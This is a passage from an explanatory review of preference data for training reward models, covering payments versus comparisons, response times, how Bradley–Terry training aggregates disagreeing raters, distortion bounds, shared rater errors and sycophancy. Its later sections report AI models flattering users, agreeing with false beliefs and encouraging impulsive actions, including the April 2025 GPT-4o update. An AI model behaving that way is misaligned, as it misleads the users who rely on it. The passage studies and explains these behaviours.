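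Whitfill and Slocum finally trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data, using direct preference optimization for the comparisons and a version with the squared error for the payments:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' choices on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
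| Agreement on pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if payments made training focus on larger differences at the expense of style. But both models agreed with raters on only about half of the new pairs, hardly better than guessing. The rows on importance, substance and style also depend on the judgment of a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which classified the pairs.

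The results also varied a lot with β, the setting that controls how far training can move the model. With a lower β, agreement was 65.0% for payments and 50.0% for comparisons. With a higher β, it was 34.0% for both, which is worse than guessing. Payments did at least as well as comparisons at every setting, but the variation makes it hard to say how large the benefit is.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that tests models against GPT-4, the model trained on payments won about 55% more often, but the difference was 2.1 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error. Both models lost or tied at least 94% of the time. They scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

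Whitfill and Slocum also report that training on payments reduced the error in predicting new payments by 56%. This shows that the payments contain a pattern a model can learn. It doesn't show that payments measure value better, because the test used the same kind of label as the training.

These experiments compare payments only with comparisons, so they leave open whether ratings would have worked just as well. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, provide some evidence on that question. They had 530 people talk to four models side by side, rate each from 0 to 100, and say how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The payments were again hypothetical. The table shows how three of the models did relative to the fourth, which had no extra training or information about the person:

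| Model | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own feedback as well as other people's | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's feedback together | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Given a description of the person | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The first model's lead was 1.33 times as large as the second's in ratings and 1.30 times as large in payments, so the two measures gave nearly the same relative sizes. For individual people, they gave the same favourite in 72.3% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. Ratings on a fine scale may therefore work about as well as payments when differences are small. Payments should have an advantage near the limits of the scale, but none of these differences came close to those limits.

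### Response time and rater agreement

Asking raters how strongly they prefer one response takes extra effort, so researchers have also looked for signs of preference strength that raters give without being asked. One is response time, since people tend to choose faster when they have a clear favourite. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can remove the need for the assumptions about noise that are otherwise required to infer preferences from noisy choices.

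Most of the work on reward learning uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total in favour of one of them reaches a threshold. A larger gap in value makes the evidence build up faster. The choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, while the average time depends on the gap as well. The formulas in Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give these values:

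| Gap between scores | How often the better option wins | Average decision time, as a share of the time for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

Choices are nearly the same for a gap of 4 as for a gap of 8, but the decision takes about half as long with the larger gap. Response time is therefore most useful when preferences are strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and finds that response times add little when preferences are weak. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times makes it grow much more slowly. They tested their method on simulated data and on preferences between images.

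Xing measured the effect in an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time was 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried far more information about the size, but still only 0.035 bits.

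A difference of 0.8 seconds would be hard to detect when raters spend a minute or more reading. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text. Raters also work at different speeds, so Kaufmann and colleagues compare times only within one rater's judgments. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' rewards in the faster ones. It can use other signs of preference strength in the same way.

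ResponseRank tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair. Response time didn't help, perhaps because the recorded times included answering other questions about each pair. Raters' own statements that a preference was clear or slight raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points, and training with it took about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, so a project that normally collects one judgment would have to pay for many more.

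What users do after reading a response seems to be a poor substitute for asking which model they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourite according to these measures matched people's stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

Response time and agreement share a weakness with choice frequencies, because they depend on how easy a difference is to notice. Raters would quickly and unanimously reject an answer with a glaring spelling mistake, but they might take longer and disagree over one that gives a plausible but dangerous dose. Xing recommends collecting response times to distinguish true ties from large differences that raters fail to resolve. But in the drift-diffusion model, a difference that raters overlook leads to the same slow, evenly split choices as a tie.

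## What pooled judgments hide: disagreement between people and errors they share

A reward model gives each response a single score, even when raters want different things. Suppose 100 people judge responses A and B. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit of benefit, and forty prefer B by 5 units. If they all pick the response they prefer, A wins 60 to 40. But the forty would gain 200 units in total from B, compared with the 60 units that the others gain from A.

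Ratings can show this if everyone uses the scale alike. The table gives one set of ratings from 1 to 7 that fits the example, before and after standardizing each person's ratings over these two responses:

| Group | Rating of A | Rating of B | Standardized A | Standardized B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 5 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 40 people | 1 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

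B leads by 1.4 points in the raw ratings, but A leads again once each person's ratings are standardized. With two ratings per person, standardization always turns the higher one into +1 and the lower one into −1, so it keeps only the direction of each preference.

With more ratings per person, the outcome depends on how people rate the other responses. If everyone's ratings have a spread of 2 points, standardization shrinks the two gaps to 0.5 and 2.5, and B keeps its lead. But if the forty feel strongly about most responses, their spread could be five times as large as the sixty's. The standardized gaps would then be equal, and A would win again. A wide spread can mean that a person has strong feelings or just prefers the ends of the scale. Standardization adjusts for spread in both cases, so correcting for scale use also removes real differences in strength of feeling.

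### How the Bradley–Terry model settles disagreements

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. The company asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant.

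Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such mixed judgments ranks responses by their Borda count, if every pair is equally common in the data. The Borda count is a voting rule that, in this setting, ranks each response by its average win rate against the others. To see what this does, add a response C that everyone finds slightly worse than B. The sixty now rank the responses A-B-C, and the forty rank them B-C-A:

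| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, even though A beats both other responses head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count.

The reward model favours B, which also has the larger total benefit here, but the match is a coincidence. If the sixty preferred A by 5 units and the forty preferred B by 1, the comparisons would be the same and the reward model would still favour B, even though A would have both majority support and the larger total benefit.

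Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context. Regression on people's reports of their own benefit can, if the reports are accurate, because squared error is lowest at the average. Comparisons also give the right order if people's differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every response. Information about the Pell Grant breaks that condition, because it matters a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest. Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule would bring other flaws. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few basic fairness conditions all at once.

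### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, it predicts an average and a spread. The chance that one response beats another then follows the normal curve from Thurstone's model, with the gap between the averages divided by √(spread₁² + spread₂²). If the averages are 1 apart, the response with the higher average has a 92% chance of winning when both spreads are 0.5 and a 64% chance when both are 2. The model can therefore fit a divided vote with a wide spread instead of nearly equal averages.

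They tested the idea on Anthropic's comparison data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The researchers removed the labels that said which was which. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, using prompts written to trick chatbots into misbehaving:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
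|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, using the low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end means judging a response by its score in nearly the worst case, which penalizes responses that are good by one standard and terrible by another. This roughly halved the harmful choices compared with the standard model, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points.

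The test used two sets of instructions, which is a simpler case than a population with many different opinions. A developer can tell from a wide distribution that people disagree about the Pell Grant, but comparisons still don't show which group has more to lose.

### How much benefit comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit of the model a training method produces. In the 60/40 example, suppose the sixty value A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the forty value A at 0 and B at 1. The average benefit is then 0.12 for A and 0.40 for B, so the ratio for a method that picks A is about 3.3.

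Gölz and colleagues assume that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. The score gap is the difference in value multiplied by β, so a higher β means more consistent choices. Some inconsistency helps the vote reflect how much people care. With a β of 5, about 27% of the sixty pick B by mistake because they hardly care, while almost none of the forty pick A, so B wins 56% of the votes. With a β of 10, fewer people make mistakes and A wins with 53%.

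The formulas in the paper give these limits when each person makes one comparison, even with unlimited data:

| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no method can avoid | Most that a standard reward model can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable because a strong preference can't move a vote much further than a moderate one. Suppose a fifth of people value response A at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With a β of 5, every pair of responses splits the votes almost exactly in half, so no method could pick out A from the votes, even though its average value is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

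Distortion also depends on the training method. For large β, a standard reward model's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the unavoidable amount. It can be far higher when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they do in practice. The reward model may then have learned its scores mostly from comparisons with a response the trained model can hardly ever give. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can grow exponentially with β in this case, and that for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit.

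An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and looks for a model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable amount, so part of the loss comes from the reward model rather than the comparisons. If each person makes several comparisons and the dataset records who made them, a method that takes into account which judgments came from the same person might reduce distortion further.

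These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't estimate how close real datasets come to them.

### Whether strength can be compared between people

Adding up benefits assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's, which economists and philosophers have long disputed. A person's choices, even between lotteries, don't show how large that person's unit is. If the numbers for the forty people were all ten times smaller, each of them would make the same choices, but their total would fall from 200 to 20, below the majority's 60. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a common scale from 0 to 1, but comparisons can't confirm that assumption.

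Asking what people would pay doesn't solve it either, because money is worth more to someone who has little of it. A low-income student might offer less for information about the Pell Grant than a rich student would for help with an essay.

Still, some comparisons of how much an outcome matters to different people are hard to reject. Missing a chance to afford college is plainly worse than having to skim an irrelevant paragraph, and a developer can see this from the consequences without asking anyone for a rating. Other cases are less clear, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

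Raters can also exaggerate if they know that the strength of their preferences counts. If the sixty rate A at 7 and B at 1, their total lead for A rises from 60 points to 360, and A wins. A still wins if the forty exaggerate in favor of B, because their total lead for B rises only to 240. When everyone exaggerates this way, the ratings show only which response each rater prefers, as the votes did.

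Comparisons limit each person to one vote per pair, but people can still vote tactically. In the example with three responses, B had the highest average win rate. If the sixty falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Hired raters may have little reason to do this, but users who care how a chatbot treats a political topic might have one.

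### Confident mistakes

Disagreement shows up in the data, for example as a divided vote, but when raters all miss the same error, their judgments look reliable. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a false claim, a majority of three raters will notice it 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

A confident tone seems to cause errors that raters share. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether each response contained particular errors, such as false claims, repetition or a refusal to answer. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. The raters were paying attention, because when the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, they gave it the lower rating over 97% of the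 time.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to sound either assertive or cautious. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

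Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. The errors that workers overlooked are stronger evidence, though the researchers' own checks aren't perfect.

Collecting a separate judgment about facts doesn't remove the problem, since the second group provided one. The workers even marked the mismatched responses as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They had probably formed a poor impression of the whole response and let it affect their other judgments.

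*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that people who work under the same strain may also shift their judgments in the same direction. Checking whether the raters agree wouldn't reveal such a shift.

### Agreeable answers

Raters may also favour responses that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters someone it should correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters chose. The effect was moderate, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured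 truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then gave crowd workers pairs of responses to a user with a mistaken belief. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had no stake in the belief, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They also couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had selected the agreeing responses for persuasiveness from thousands of attempts.

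Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak and varies between projects. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable each response was in three comparison datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred response was more agreeable | Preferred response was less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
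| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Part of this is harmless, because a response should agree with a user who is right. The difference was +14.5 points for correct factual claims in Anthropic's data. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was +23.4 points on Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's users were judging answers to their own questions, which may have made them like agreement more.

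Even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that sycophancy increases when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high scores. Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a false claim agree with it, and the reward model always scores these slightly higher than the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of four responses raises the share that agree to 76%, and picking from 16 raises it to 99.7%. Real responses differ in other ways that affect their scores, so the effect is usually smaller. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses with the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

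### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs reward, so its contribution is likely but not established.

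The tests before release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI also acknowledged in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

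Adapting the model to each user would avoid forcing one compromise on everyone, but it could increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

### Whether the format matters here

In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's user tests collected both thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. The company doesn't report the results for each format separately, so nobody outside can tell whether there was any sign of the problem in the comparisons, or whether the episode favours comparisons over ratings.

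The format could make some difference to how users judge flattering answers. Users are more likely to miss a serious objection that a flattering answer leaves out when they see that answer alone, but the flattery might also look more attractive next to a more critical answer.

Who the judges are and what instructions they receive seem to matter at least as much as the format. The preference for agreement ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points across the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyzed, although all three consist of comparisons. The bias toward confident answers appears both in the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected and in the comparisons that Anthropic's crowd workers made. Expert judges, time to check answers and access to reliable sources would probably help more than a different format. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to have similar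 people judge the same agreeable and critical responses in both ways.

### Reasons, conditions and second thoughts

Neither format records why someone made a judgment. Two raters might both prefer the longer paracetamol answer, one because it warns about cold remedies and the other because it looks more thorough. Only the first rater's preference is a reason to teach the model to add warnings, but both preferences are recorded identically.

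Judgments can also depend on conditions that the form has no place to record. A rater might prefer the full answer for most users but the single sentence for a nurse who needs only the limit. A rater who chose the friendly answer with the overdose would surely take that choice back after learning the safe dose, but the dataset would still contain it.

Critics conclude from these gaps that preference data are a poor record of what people value, however much developers collect. Lambert argues that preferences drift, depend on context and combine many qualities that a reward model reduces to one number. He cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still wish for a chatbot that would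 point out its flaws, but a click made in the moment records only the enjoyment.

In defence of these methods, developers don't have to rely on raters' clicks alone. OpenAI gave the raters for InstructGPT pages of guidance on what makes a response helpful, truthful and harmless. With written criteria, developers can give reasons in advance and specify when each one applies. Raters can also write critiques or mark the exact words they object to. This gives developers more information but takes more work to collect. Discussion gives people a chance to reconsider their judgments, as it did for the researchers on the summarization project.

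These additions supply only part of what is missing. People may not know what influenced them, and Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking raters for justifications fully reveals their biases. Written reasons are also useful in training only if they improve the reward model, and in *HelpSteer2-Preference* they made it worse. Lambert adds that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model follows the instructions its raters received.

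Scoring criteria can themselves introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a model judge favour sycophantic responses. They trained a small language model with scoring instructions that emphasized these values, and it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played them down. The effect was modest even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

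Somebody also has to choose the criteria. The company in the Pell Grant example could tell raters to favour responses that mention the grant whenever a student might qualify. That would protect the minority whose needs didn't show in the votes, but the company would be deciding that those needs matter more than the majority's mild preference.
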